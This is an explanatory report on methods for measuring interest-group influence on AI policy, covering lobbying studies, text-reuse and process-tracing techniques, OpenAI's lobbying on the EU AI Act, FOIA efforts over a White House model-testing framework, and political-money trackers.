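Later interviews don't solve the problem, since people may misremember or still be bluffing. What a group accepts is better evidence. A company that publicly supports a five-year compromise has shown that five years is better for it than nothing, whatever it asked for in May.

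### Luck

EPIC got exactly what it wanted on July 1, 2025, as did the state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors who had also opposed the moratorium. In Barry's terms, much of EPIC's success may have been luck, and the measure can't show how much each opponent contributed.

The 99–1 margin is a poor guide to how close the moratorium came to passing. Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep it. Even Cruz, who had spent weeks defending it, voted to remove it, because by then it was going to lose. Cruz told reporters that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not withdrawn, and blamed "outside interests", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Blackburn cited problems with the wording. Cruz had an obvious motive to say that the votes were there. If they were,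 the realistic alternative to removal was a five-year ban with exemptions, and anyone who helped change Blackburn's mind had more influence than the rest of the opposition combined, but a table of positions and outcomes can't show who that was.

### Where the positions come from

Most of the data behind these scores come from officials' memories or from documents that groups submit. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall used data from INTEREURO, a research project on lobbying in the EU. Its researchers held 95 interviews with European Commission officials, averaging 70 minutes, and asked them to place every prominent group on a scale for each disputed issue. To check the answers, they compared 251 placements with written submissions that other researchers had coded by hand without using the interviews. The two sources agreed closely, at 0.87 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

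The best example of coding positions on AI is *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023), which studied responses to an EU public consultation in 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Of the 1,216 responses, the study excluded 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Businesses submitted about 40 percent of the remaining 505.

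Respondents to the questionnaire rated the importance of six concerns about AI, such as discrimination and safety risks, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). They used the same scale to rate six mandatory requirements, covering training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight and liability. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of six ratings and estimated the typical score for each type of respondent.

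| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public bodies | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other groups and wanted looser rules, but they still rated mandatory requirements above "important". Technology companies did not differ reliably from other businesses on how strict the rules should be (4.06 against 4.22). The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with a stronger AI industry.

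The study measures what groups asked for, but not what they got. Extending it to do so would be difficult. The 2024 act imposes mandatory requirements for high-risk systems on at least five of the six topics, so a researcher might code the outcome as 5. Every type of respondent would then be within about a point of complete success, including businesses that complained about the act. The questions did not cover what the groups disagreed about. In their written comments, business groups warned against burdensome requirements and tended to prefer self-regulation, while PICUM, an NGO that works on migrants' rights, wanted an outside body to judge compliance. A useful scale would run from self-assessment to outside inspection, or cover which systems count as high-risk. The answers also predate ChatGPT, and some of these groups have probably changed their minds.

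### Why business scores badly in Brussels

INTEREURO's data cover 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010, broken into 112 issues, with 1,043 placements of groups that lobbied on them. On the 0-to-100 scale, citizen groups did much better than business:

| | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| Share that gained more than 5 points | 39% | 65% |
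| Share that lost more than 5 points | 44% | 12% |
| Average gain on high-conflict issues | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Average gain on low-conflict issues | 9.6 | 15.8 |

The gap remained when the researchers controlled for the groups' expertise, number of allies and distance from the Commission's position. Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen, in *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, conclude that business has no more influence than other interests over EU policy. They stress that public institutions can help or hinder lobbyists.

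Some of the gap comes from the scoring formula. A group that wants the status quo has *x* = *R*, so its gain is 0 − |*x* − *O*|, which is never above zero. In these data, 36 percent of business groups wanted exactly the reversion point, usually no new EU rules. Such a company scores 0 if it defeats a law completely, while an environmental group that gets everything it asked for scores up to 100. The researchers also tried a formula that gives credit for ending up close to the outcome, and business still did worse. But even under that formula, a group that fully preserves the status quo gets half the score of a group that fully wins a reform.

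Another objection is that the study begins only once the Commission has made a proposal. If companies persuaded officials to drop an idea before then, it is not among the 70 proposals in the sample. The researchers accept this limit, but reply that business often bitterly opposed the proposals they studied, which would be odd if business controlled the agenda.

When a US AI audit bill fails, a company that opposed it and a safety group that supported it both have a gain of zero, though the company got everything it wanted. It would be better to report each group's gain alongside the distance between its position and the final outcome, and to compare defenders of the status quo only with each other.

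### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three co-authors chose Washington lobbyists at random and asked each one which issue had most recently taken up their time. This gave them 98 issues, including some that never reached a vote. For each issue they identified the groups involved, recorded their positions, money and allies, and checked up to four years later whether policy had changed.

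About 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. Dür also reports from the project that business groups were only slightly more successful than others.

A weak correlation between money and success doesn't show that money is irrelevant, because we would expect one both if lobbying achieves nothing and if groups spend until they match their opponents. Suppose a chipmaker spends $5 million supporting an export bill and a rival spends $5 million opposing it. Spending can't predict the winner because the two sides are equal, but either might have lost had it spent nothing. In the study, rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, which evened out the totals.

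The status quo may itself reflect earlier lobbying. An industry that won favourable tax treatment decades ago needs only to keep it, so a study of present campaigns will find only a low-key effort to defend it. Baumgartner and colleagues make this argument themselves, and it helps to explain why lobbying money seems to change policy so little. The argument applies less to federal AI law, which has no long history of lobbying victories behind it.

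The status quo helps companies that want no safety rules, and it helps states and consumer groups in the dispute over preemption. Most attempts at change fail, and AI bills in Congress fail even more often, so an opponent's success rate means little unless a researcher compares it with the failure rate of bills that nobody fought.

A researcher could repeat the study for AI by drawing lobbyists at random from the federal filings that mention AI, asking each about the last AI issue they had worked on, and following those issues through the next two Congresses. Unlike a sample of bills, this would include quiet work on procurement and chip exports. It would miss the work of unregistered advisers and chief executives.

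### What 1,779 survey questions show

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page asked more broadly whose preferences predict what the government does. They collected 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about whether people favoured a specific policy change. For each question, they estimated the opinions of people with middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile, and scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. They then checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

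On its own, the opinion of middle-income Americans predicted policy fairly well. When the model also included the opinion of affluent Americans and the positions of interest groups, the effect of middle-income opinion almost disappeared (0.03), while the effects of affluent opinion (0.76) and interest groups (0.56) remained large. The government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that only one in five affluent people supported, compared with 45 percent of those that four in five supported.

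Critics have pointed out that the groups rarely disagree. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people were on the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle-income group 47 percent. The model also explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

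Gilens and Page call the agreement "democracy by coincidence." They argue that middle-income people often get what they want because the affluent happen to want it too, which is different from having power. This is again Barry's distinction between luck and decisiveness. Their reply is logically sound, but the claim about power then rests on the minority of questions where the two groups disagree, and the evidence there is thinner than the famous coefficients suggest. Affluence is also only a stand-in for power, since people at the 90th income percentile are comfortable professionals rather than owners of AI companies.

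Few AI proposals have become law, so the same design would have little data. If the government adopted 45 percent of 20 AI proposals that affluent people strongly support and 18 percent of 20 that they mostly oppose, as in the original study, the 27-point gap would fall just short of statistical significance. Congress has adopted AI bills at much lower rates, which would leave almost nothing to compare. Public opinion also varies less than researchers need, since nearly everyone tells pollsters that AI should have some rules.

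Researchers can get more cases by splitting each decision into parts. Dür divided the EU's position in a round of world trade talks into 19 aspects and checked business demands against each one. Researchers could similarly split an AI law into separate issues such as liability, audits, exemptions for small firms and penalties. But fewer groups will have a known position on each narrow issue, and the parts of one bill are not independent, because legislators often trade one for another. Researchers can also study states, which produce hundreds of outcomes a year, and take groups' positions from registers that record them.

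### Looking for copied text

Legislators sometimes adopt a group's words as well as its ideas. *Text reuse* methods look for this by cutting each document into overlapping phrases (words 1 to 10, then 2 to 11, and so on) and listing the phrases that two documents share. The researcher sets a threshold for what counts as a match. Five-word phrases catch light borrowing but also pick up ordinary expressions, while ten-word phrases rarely match by accident.

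Some long matches still aren't evidence of influence. Bills in the same state all begin with the same enacting formula, and many AI bills use the federal government's definition of artificial intelligence, so two bills that share it may both have copied it from federal law. Researchers remove such boilerplate before counting, typically by deleting any phrase that appears in a large share of all bills, and then read the remaining matches.

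Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, studied model legislation from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation that brings conservative state legislators together with companies. Legislators were more likely to use ALEC's proposals when they had little time and few staff to write their own, especially if they already sympathised with business. This suggests that outside groups do drafting work for legislators who agree with them, as well as persuading those who don't. Few state legislators have staff who understand AI, so they seem likely to borrow heavily when writing AI bills.

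Journalists at USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity ran a larger search in 2019. They found more than 10,000 state bills from the previous eight years that were almost entirely copied from model legislation. More than 2,100 of these, about a fifth, became law, but that share is hard to interpret without knowing how often ordinary bills pass.

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) applied text-reuse analysis to the AI guidance that 35 states and Puerto Rico gave schools, and found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases. This count can overstate the extent of copying, because a single copied paragraph of 100 words contains 91 overlapping ten-word phrases. Fewer than 70 such paragraphs would account for the total.

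They also used a language model to score how similar sentences were in meaning, where 1 is identical. A threshold of 0.80 catches close paraphrases, and 88 sentences matched at 0.98, which they treat as verbatim copying. Much of the borrowed material came from TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative that publishes a template for schools. Wyoming used the template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it.

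The copying shows influence that official credits mostly leave out. Of the 22 jurisdictions that credit contributors to their guidance, 21 cite a nonprofit, but only seven list one as a contributor. States cite another state's work 61 times, but openly adopt something from it in only eight of those citations.

Memon and colleagues don't infer from the matching phrases who copied whom, and they say the results are not evidence of misconduct. When two states share a paragraph, either may have copied the other, or both may have used a third document. Publication dates would often show which explanation is right, but 72 percent of the guidance documents have no version history. The study's first author also co-wrote Washington's guidance, one of the documents that other states cite most.

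The matching text proves only that the state drew on the template. It doesn't show that technology companies shaped the template, although Code.org, which helped to launch TeachAI, has received money from them. To show that, an investigator would need the template's drafts or evidence about who wrote them. The guidance isn't binding, so its effect on classrooms is a separate question.

There are fewer documented cases of groups supplying wording for binding AI laws. In Britain, ControlAI openly helped to draft a parliamentary amendment on emergency shutdown powers, but the sponsors might have written something similar without its help. In Colorado, the software association BSA submitted a marked-up copy of the 2024 AI Act more than a year before the state replaced it. An investigator could list BSA's edits, check which ones appear in the 2026 replacement, and set aside any that other groups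 or the governor had already proposed.

That comparison would have to cover deletions as well as additions. Colorado's new law dropped the duties to prevent discrimination and assess risks. When a group successfully asks for a duty to be removed, its request and the final law have no shared phrase for the software to find.

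## Reconstructing how a decision was made

Even a word-for-word match between a law and a company's request doesn't show how the law came about. Investigators can use *process tracing* to find out, following a single decision through its drafts, letters, minutes and participants. They list the plausible explanations, work out what the record should contain if each were true, and only then search it, because someone with a favourite explanation can make almost any document seem to fit afterwards.

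### What a missing email is worth

Suppose a company writes to officials asking them to delete a clause from a draft AI law, and they delete it. The letter may have persuaded them, or they might have deleted the clause anyway.

If the letter persuaded the drafters, it must have arrived before the deletion. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called a check like this a *hoop test*. An explanation that fails it is almost certainly wrong, but passing proves little, since many letters arrive before decisions they did not affect. An internal email in which the drafter credits the letter would be a *smoking gun*. Finding one would nearly prove the explanation, but few drafters write such emails, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against it.

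Bayes' rule puts numbers on this:

odds after the search = odds before × (chance of the result if the letter persuaded them ÷ chance of the result if they would have acted anyway)

The table starts from even odds and uses invented probabilities.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the letter persuaded them | Chance if they would have acted anyway | Probability that the letter worked, if found | Same, if not found |
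|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter arrived before the deletion | 99% | 60% | 62% | 2% |
| Email crediting the letter | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The most common result is probably a letter that arrived in time but no email. If the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, the odds that the letter worked are (0.99 ÷ 0.60) × (0.80 ÷ 0.99) = 1.33, or a 57 percent chance. A careful search has then raised the probability only slightly from the initial 50 percent.

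The 20 percent is the chance that someone wrote the email, kept it and released it. If the agency keeps its files closed, an investigator will find no email whichever explanation is true, so its absence should not change the odds.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act put its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software for hiring. It had no special rules for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many tasks. In April 2022 the European Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed adding some AI-generated text to the high-risk list.

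OpenAI's part in what followed is unusually well documented because TIME obtained records from the Commission through freedom-of-information requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper asking them to scrap an amendment that would have made generative AI high-risk if its output could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". OpenAI argued that the act's labelling rules were enough. It also wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions, and permission to make quick safety updates without a lengthy official assessment.

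The text that Parliament approved on June 14, 2023 did not include the amendment. Parliament instead created a category for "foundation models", with a shorter list of duties such as assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. Perrigo calls this the final text, but it was Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council, and the EU did not adopt the act until 2024.

Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights, who reviewed the paper for TIME, concluded, "They got what they asked for." That is a finding of preference attainment, and it has at least four possible explanations.

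| Explanation | What it predicts | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper persuaded the drafters | The people who changed the text had the paper first | Commission and Council officials had it, but Parliament made the change |
| Other companies did it | Similar requests from other firms | Google and Microsoft had made a similar case |
| Member states did it | Governments objected before June 2023 | The Council's text of December 2022 was stricter on this point |
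| Officials changed their own minds | Reasons for the change that did not depend on lobbying | The act already had labelling rules, and ChatGPT had come out in the meantime |

The mismatch in the first row is the biggest problem for the simple story. The Council adopted its position about three months after its officials received the paper. That text would have applied adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk purposes, which is roughly what OpenAI had feared. So the Council had the paper but did not follow its main argument, and Parliament, which dropped the amendment, is not among the recipients Perrigo names. OpenAI may well have reached members of Parliament separately. Parliament's lead negotiators already had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, so their meeting lists from September 2022 to June 2023 are the obvious place to check.

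Google and Microsoft had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose systems. Their involvement complicates the counterfactual definition of influence. Suppose all three companies made the same request and any one of them would have been enough. Without OpenAI, the outcome would have been the same, so its influence is zero, and the same is true of each of the others. Without all three, the amendment would have survived, so their joint influence is 1. In such cases researchers should estimate the influence of the coalition, because studying one company at a time will either credit it with the whole group's work or find no influence.

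France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models in November 2023, months after Parliament had voted on its June text. Member state influence is therefore a poor explanation for that text, but a better one for the enacted law.

The officials' own thinking is the hardest explanation to test. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its input, which suggests that at least some of them were still undecided. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 then put general-purpose AI at the centre of the debate. Once Parliament had decided to write separate rules for foundation models, it had less need for an amendment that covered the same systems through the high-risk list.

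Finding OpenAI's most unusual requests in Parliament's text would be better evidence of its influence. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told TIME that an exemption added after September 2022, for systems that merely assist human decisions, "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But any business that uses software in hiring would want that exemption. The case for OpenAI's influence would be much stronger if the text had named exam questions drafted for a human to edit.

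The choice of starting point matters here too. OpenAI ended up with lighter duties than under the amendment but heavier ones than under the 2021 proposal, because the enacted law contains a chapter on general-purpose models that the proposal lacked.

The documents show what OpenAI asked for, when it asked and who received the request, which no lobbying register would reveal. They also show that OpenAI sought lighter rules in private before its chief executive, Sam Altman, toured world capitals calling for regulation. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since a company can consistently support licences for the most powerful systems and object to a high-risk label for GPT-3. TIME requested only documents about OpenAI. The same request for Google, Microsoft and the consumer groups would show whether OpenAI's argument was distinctive.

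### Asking the people involved

Documents seldom record why someone changed their mind, so investigators also interview the participants. Nearly everyone with first-hand knowledge has a reason to distort their account. A lobbyist who wants a contract renewed may claim credit for the decision, and an official may say it was made on its merits. A campaigner who lost may exaggerate the opponent's strength, while a company may play down its role to avoid a backlash.

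Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about how industry influences US policy on general-purpose AI. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former; five were with academics and researchers; and ten were with people in civil society, four of them in Europe. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed people a table of possible channels of influence, invited them to add others and asked which mattered most.

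| Channel | What it means | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials' deference to technical prestige or famous executives | 7 |
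| Media capture | Sponsored content and close ties with journalists | 7 |

The counts show in how many interviews a channel was named as important, not how much policy it changed, so agenda-setting can rank above advocacy without having more effect. The prompt table may also have led to some answers. Donations and gifts were named in four interviews, but these interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed.

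Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many worried about the level of industry influence. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to keep out competitors, the form of capture that critics of AI regulation usually warn about.

Wei and colleagues contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, which avoided self-serving denials but also excluded the people who know what the companies asked for. They acknowledge that their sample was not random. Only two interviews were with people in Congress, so much of the evidence comes from people who watch lawmakers from outside.

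Agreement between interviewees can also mislead. Two independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for looser EU rules. The press had already covered the case, so both may have been repeating the same story. The basic facts also need checking, because Wei and colleagues call O a co-founder of Mistral, while Birhane and colleagues describe him as a shareholder and adviser.

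Interviews are most useful when they produce claims an investigator can verify. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer had left for Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. An investigator can check the job change and the guest list, then look for records of who chose the guests.

A *reputation survey* asks many informed people to name or rank the most influential groups. The sociologist Floyd Hunter made the approach famous with a study of Atlanta in the 1950s. These surveys are inexpensive and can pick up private advice that no register covers. But if 40 congressional aides have all read about Jensen Huang's friendship with the president, their 40 votes for Nvidia are little better evidence than one. Asking about a particular clause and how the respondent knows helps distinguish people with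 direct knowledge from those repeating news coverage. Answers that go against the respondent's interest, such as a lobbyist's admission that a campaign achieved nothing, deserve extra weight.

### Coding the news

Birhane and colleagues looked for corporate capture in news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, from lobbying and private meetings to retaliation against whistleblowers and hyping technology. They searched 100 articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances.

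The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that experts on the project had collected. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. To find these, the researchers started with 24,629 Google News results, kept only those from Reuters, filtered the titles by keyword and by hand, and sampled from the remaining 181. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* wrongly describes all 100 stories as coverage of the summits and the negotiations.

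The source made a large difference:

| | 25 articles collected by the experts | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention the revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no sign of capture | 0 | 11 |

Lobbying was a marginal tactic in Reuters' coverage of 2023–25, even though the number of registered AI lobbyists was rising fast. This is probably because reporters at a summit write about speeches and announcements. The frequencies therefore describe what Reuters covered, not what companies did. The keyword filter also favoured stories about companies, since ten of its 17 terms were company names, "Musk" or "CEO". A story about a union or a safety group had to match a general term such as "policy" or "summit".

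Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. Exact agreement is hard to reach with 27 options and several possible per article, but no overlap in more than a third of the articles is a poor result. The pairs then discussed every disagreement and dropped labels they could not agree on. Discussion catches oversights, but a different pair might have settled on different labels. The best check would be for a second team to code the same articles from the published codebook.

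Some categories assume what a study of influence would have to prove. One mechanism is "government adopting industry framing", but a minister who says that regulation stifles innovation may have believed it before meeting any company. Another common label covers companies that disregard existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, which is not in itself an attempt to change policy. The list also includes research funding and public campaigns, which safety groups and their donors use as well. The study looked only for corporate capture, so it can't show that companies do these things more than others do.

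Birhane and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of causal effects on regulation, or even of correlations with it. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency therefore rests on other arguments. The rise from about two mechanisms per article in the earlier periods to about three around the 2025 Paris summit may reflect growing pressure from industry or a different mix of news. The list of mechanisms is probably the study's most useful product, because an investigator can use it to check that a set of rival explanations is complete.

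### Decisions that leave little record

News coding and interviews work only for decisions that somebody noticed. A bill that no one introduces has no number, hearing or vote. Keeping a bill off the agenda sometimes leaves indirect traces, such as a sponsor who announces a bill and then stops mentioning it, or a model bill that appears in a dozen states but not in a similar neighbouring state. These traces can help an investigator choose whom to interview, but they don't show whether a company, a lack of time or a lack of votes stopped the bill.

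A leaked draft, such as that of Anthropic's AI safety bill in October 2026, gives researchers a dated text to compare with later bills. According to Lau and colleagues, this draft would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if it was foreseeably about to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Finding those figures in a 2027 bill wouldn't prove that its drafters copied Anthropic, because California's 2025 law on frontier AI already uses them. A more distinctive provision would require evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to report imminent risks within 72 hours.

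Private advice is harder to reconstruct. One person Wei and colleagues interviewed had attended dinners that stretched the limits on gifts "to their broadest definition". Nobody takes minutes at such events, and the guests' memories fade, so interviews soon afterwards are more useful than those held years later.

### The unpublished testing framework

In 2026 the White House drew up a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models before their release. The administration finalised it in August but did not publish it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that, without publication, it is unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the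 left and right had asked for its publication.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have read the framework, while the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This is good evidence of unequal access, but it doesn't show that the companies influenced the text, since officials may have shown them a finished document.

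On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for records on the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release, and it later sued to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government handed over 132 pages. The AI commentator Gary Marcus, who saw them, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Later that month the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but on October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found in response, totalling 60 pages (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*; The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

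Even a complete refusal to release records can produce some evidence. In a lawsuit, the government normally has to provide a *Vaughn index*, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. The index in this case lists a seven-page framework dated July 31, 2026, and a seven-page draft executive order on AI security dated May 24. These entries show that officials were drafting policy by late May and had a text of the framework by the end of July, but not whose ideas went into either document.

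The government withheld the framework under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged communications within or between agencies. The last exemption gives weaker protection to letters from companies, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that it did not cover documents that outside groups had sent an agency to advance their own interests. Companies can still object that a letter contains trade secrets, which a separate exemption covers.

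Protect Democracy's narrowed request does not cover such letters. According to Bot Mutiny, the request's four categories are the framework's text, the terms officials gave companies for a related clearinghouse, the identity of the framework's "trusted partners", and the legal authority for the programme. The lawsuit could therefore succeed completely and still not reveal what any company asked for. To find that out, someone would need to request correspondence between named officials and the companies' staff, perhaps from May 24 to July 31, the period the index suggests.

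If those files stay closed, failing to find conclusive evidence of industry influence will not show whether such evidence exists. Secrecy is not good evidence of influence either, since a government may have real security reasons to hide how it tests models for dangerous abilities.

### Calendars and visitor logs

Officials' calendars and building visitor logs can show that a meeting took place even when nobody kept minutes. Federal agencies often release calendars on request. Suppose a Commerce Department calendar shows a meeting with a chipmaker on July 20, and a duty in the July 15 draft is missing from the July 31 version. The explanation that the chipmaker influenced the change passes a hoop test, but so does an explanation crediting any other company that officials met between the two versions.

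White House visitor logs are harder to get because a federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover records of visits to the president's offices. The Obama administration voluntarily published most of its logs, Trump ended the practice in 2017, and Biden resumed it. A published log gives the visitor's name, the time and the person visited, who may be only the aide who booked the room. It omits the subject of the meeting and does not cover phone calls, video meetings or dinners elsewhere.

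The Freedom of Information Act also doesn't cover the president's closest advisers while the president is in office. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can begin to request their papers five years after an administration ends, or early 2034 for the current one. Some categories, including confidential advice to the president, can stay closed for up to 12 years.

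## Combining the records in one tracker

Reconstructing one decision can take months, and some of the documents that would settle what happened may stay closed into the 2030s. A *tracker*, a maintained dataset or map of attempts to influence policy, covers many more people and organisations but gives little detail on any one decision. If it combines several kinds of record, readers can see, for example, that a super PAC donor also runs a company that lobbies. But its builders have to decide which names belong to the same organisation and whose money funded each payment, and those choices can completely change the result.

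### What the existing trackers join

Bloomberg Government launched an interactive AI Influence Map in May 2026. Its *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026) promises to visualise a "complex and interconnected web of influence". Its *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) describes the map more modestly, as exploring who is trying to shape the rules, which is activity rather than influence. Only subscribers can see the full account, so the public can't check what a line between two names means.

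The free trackers are easier to check, but most of them cover only election money. White takes most of the data for her site, Tech Influence Watch, from the FEC. Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, runs a similar site, described in *About This Tracker*. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026) adds state filings from Texas and Illinois, which trackers limited to federal races leave out. It found that committees linked to Meta had spent $1.6 million in those two states by early March.

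| Tracker | Records | Updates | What a link to a company means | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government's map | Not explained publicly | Not explained publicly | Not explained publicly | Little without a subscription |
| White's Tech Influence Watch | FEC filings, some advert data and news reports | Close to real time | The company gave money, or a donor named it as employer | Method and code |
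| Transformer's tracker | FEC filings | Every six hours | The same, with company and staff money kept apart | Method |
| *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* | FEC, Texas and Illinois filings, press reports | Dated editions | A filing, a statement or press report, or a "relationship" | The source of each link |

The last tracker's labels are worth copying because a payment on a federal form and a reported friendship are very different kinds of evidence. PowerMap's *Methodology* describes the widest combination of records, covering campaign finance, lobbying reports, nonprofits' tax returns, foreign-agent registrations and federal contracts. PowerMap isn't specific to AI, so users have to pick out the relevant names themselves.

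Some tracker builders take sides. White's site argues that the crypto and AI industries are buying influence. Common Dreams reports that the progressive group Demand Progress built AI Money Watch to follow only Leading the Future, the network opposed to strict regulation. The tracker's figures may be accurate, but a reader who relied on it alone would not learn about Public First, the rival network.

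Agreement between trackers isn't always independent confirmation. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* lists Transformer, OpenSecrets and press reports among its sources, so a mistake in one of them could be repeated in the tracker.

### Matching names

Matching records by name can wrongly merge separate groups. Public First is a super PAC and Public First Action is a nonprofit, and only the super PAC has to name its donors. Software that merges similar names would treat them as one group.

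Strict name matching can list one person as two. Transformer's list of donors employed at Anthropic seems to include one researcher twice, once with the surname first. The entries show $550,000 and $240,000 for the same committee, which add up to the tracker's $790,000 total for that committee. The total is right, but anyone looking up the researcher under only one name would understate the gift. Fixed identifiers, such as FEC committee numbers and nonprofits' tax numbers, prevent most of these errors for organisations. Individual donors have no public number, so someone has to check them by hand.

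A tracker that assigns a subsidiary's lobbying to its parent company should do so only from the date of the purchase. For example, Campaign Legal Center notes that SpaceX now owns Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. A tracker could list xAI's lobbying under SpaceX from the date of that purchase, but it should not count SpaceX's lobbying on rockets as AI lobbying.

Trade association spending is harder to assign to individual companies. The Data Center Coalition, to which both OpenAI and Anthropic belong, spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios. Recording membership as a link with no dollar value is better than guessing each member's share.

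### Company money and personal money

White credits a company with its own gifts and with gifts from anyone who names it as their employer. A chart in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, published when the site launched, put OpenAI at $37.6 million and Anthropic at $20 million.

Yet OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. The chart and this statement can both be true, because the money in the chart came from people who work at OpenAI. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, reports that they gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. White's figure is about three-quarters of that $50 million, probably because some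 of the gifts are in Anna Brockman's name and list a different employer.

The employer rule can also add together gifts to rival groups. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that some OpenAI staff promised in July 2026 to give over $200,000 in total to the Guardrails Alliance, which competes with Leading the Future. If those employees name OpenAI on the form, the rule will add their gifts to the Brockmans' in OpenAI's total.

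Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* separates a company's own money from money given by its founders and employees. It lists $40 million from Anthropic and $5.29 million from Anthropic's employees. For the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, it lists no company money and $50 million from the founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) instead attributed half of that money to the firm and its founders together. The distinction between company and personal money matters less for founders whose firm is named after them than for a researcher at Anthropic, but a tracker should still record the payer and the employer in separate fields so that readers can count the money either way.

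AnthroPAC, Anthropic's political action committee, falls between the two categories. The company set it up and employees fund it, giving up to $5,000 each per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Transformer counts its receipts, about $360,000, as individual donations.

### Counting each dollar once

Money often passes through several committees in a network before anyone spends it. The simplest protection is to count it only when it enters:

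network total = everything its members received − transfers between members

Axios reported that Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026 and sent $13 million to affiliated groups. If the transfers were made in that quarter and the affiliates raised nothing else, adding up every committee's receipts would give $38 million, and subtracting the transfers would give the correct total of $25 million.

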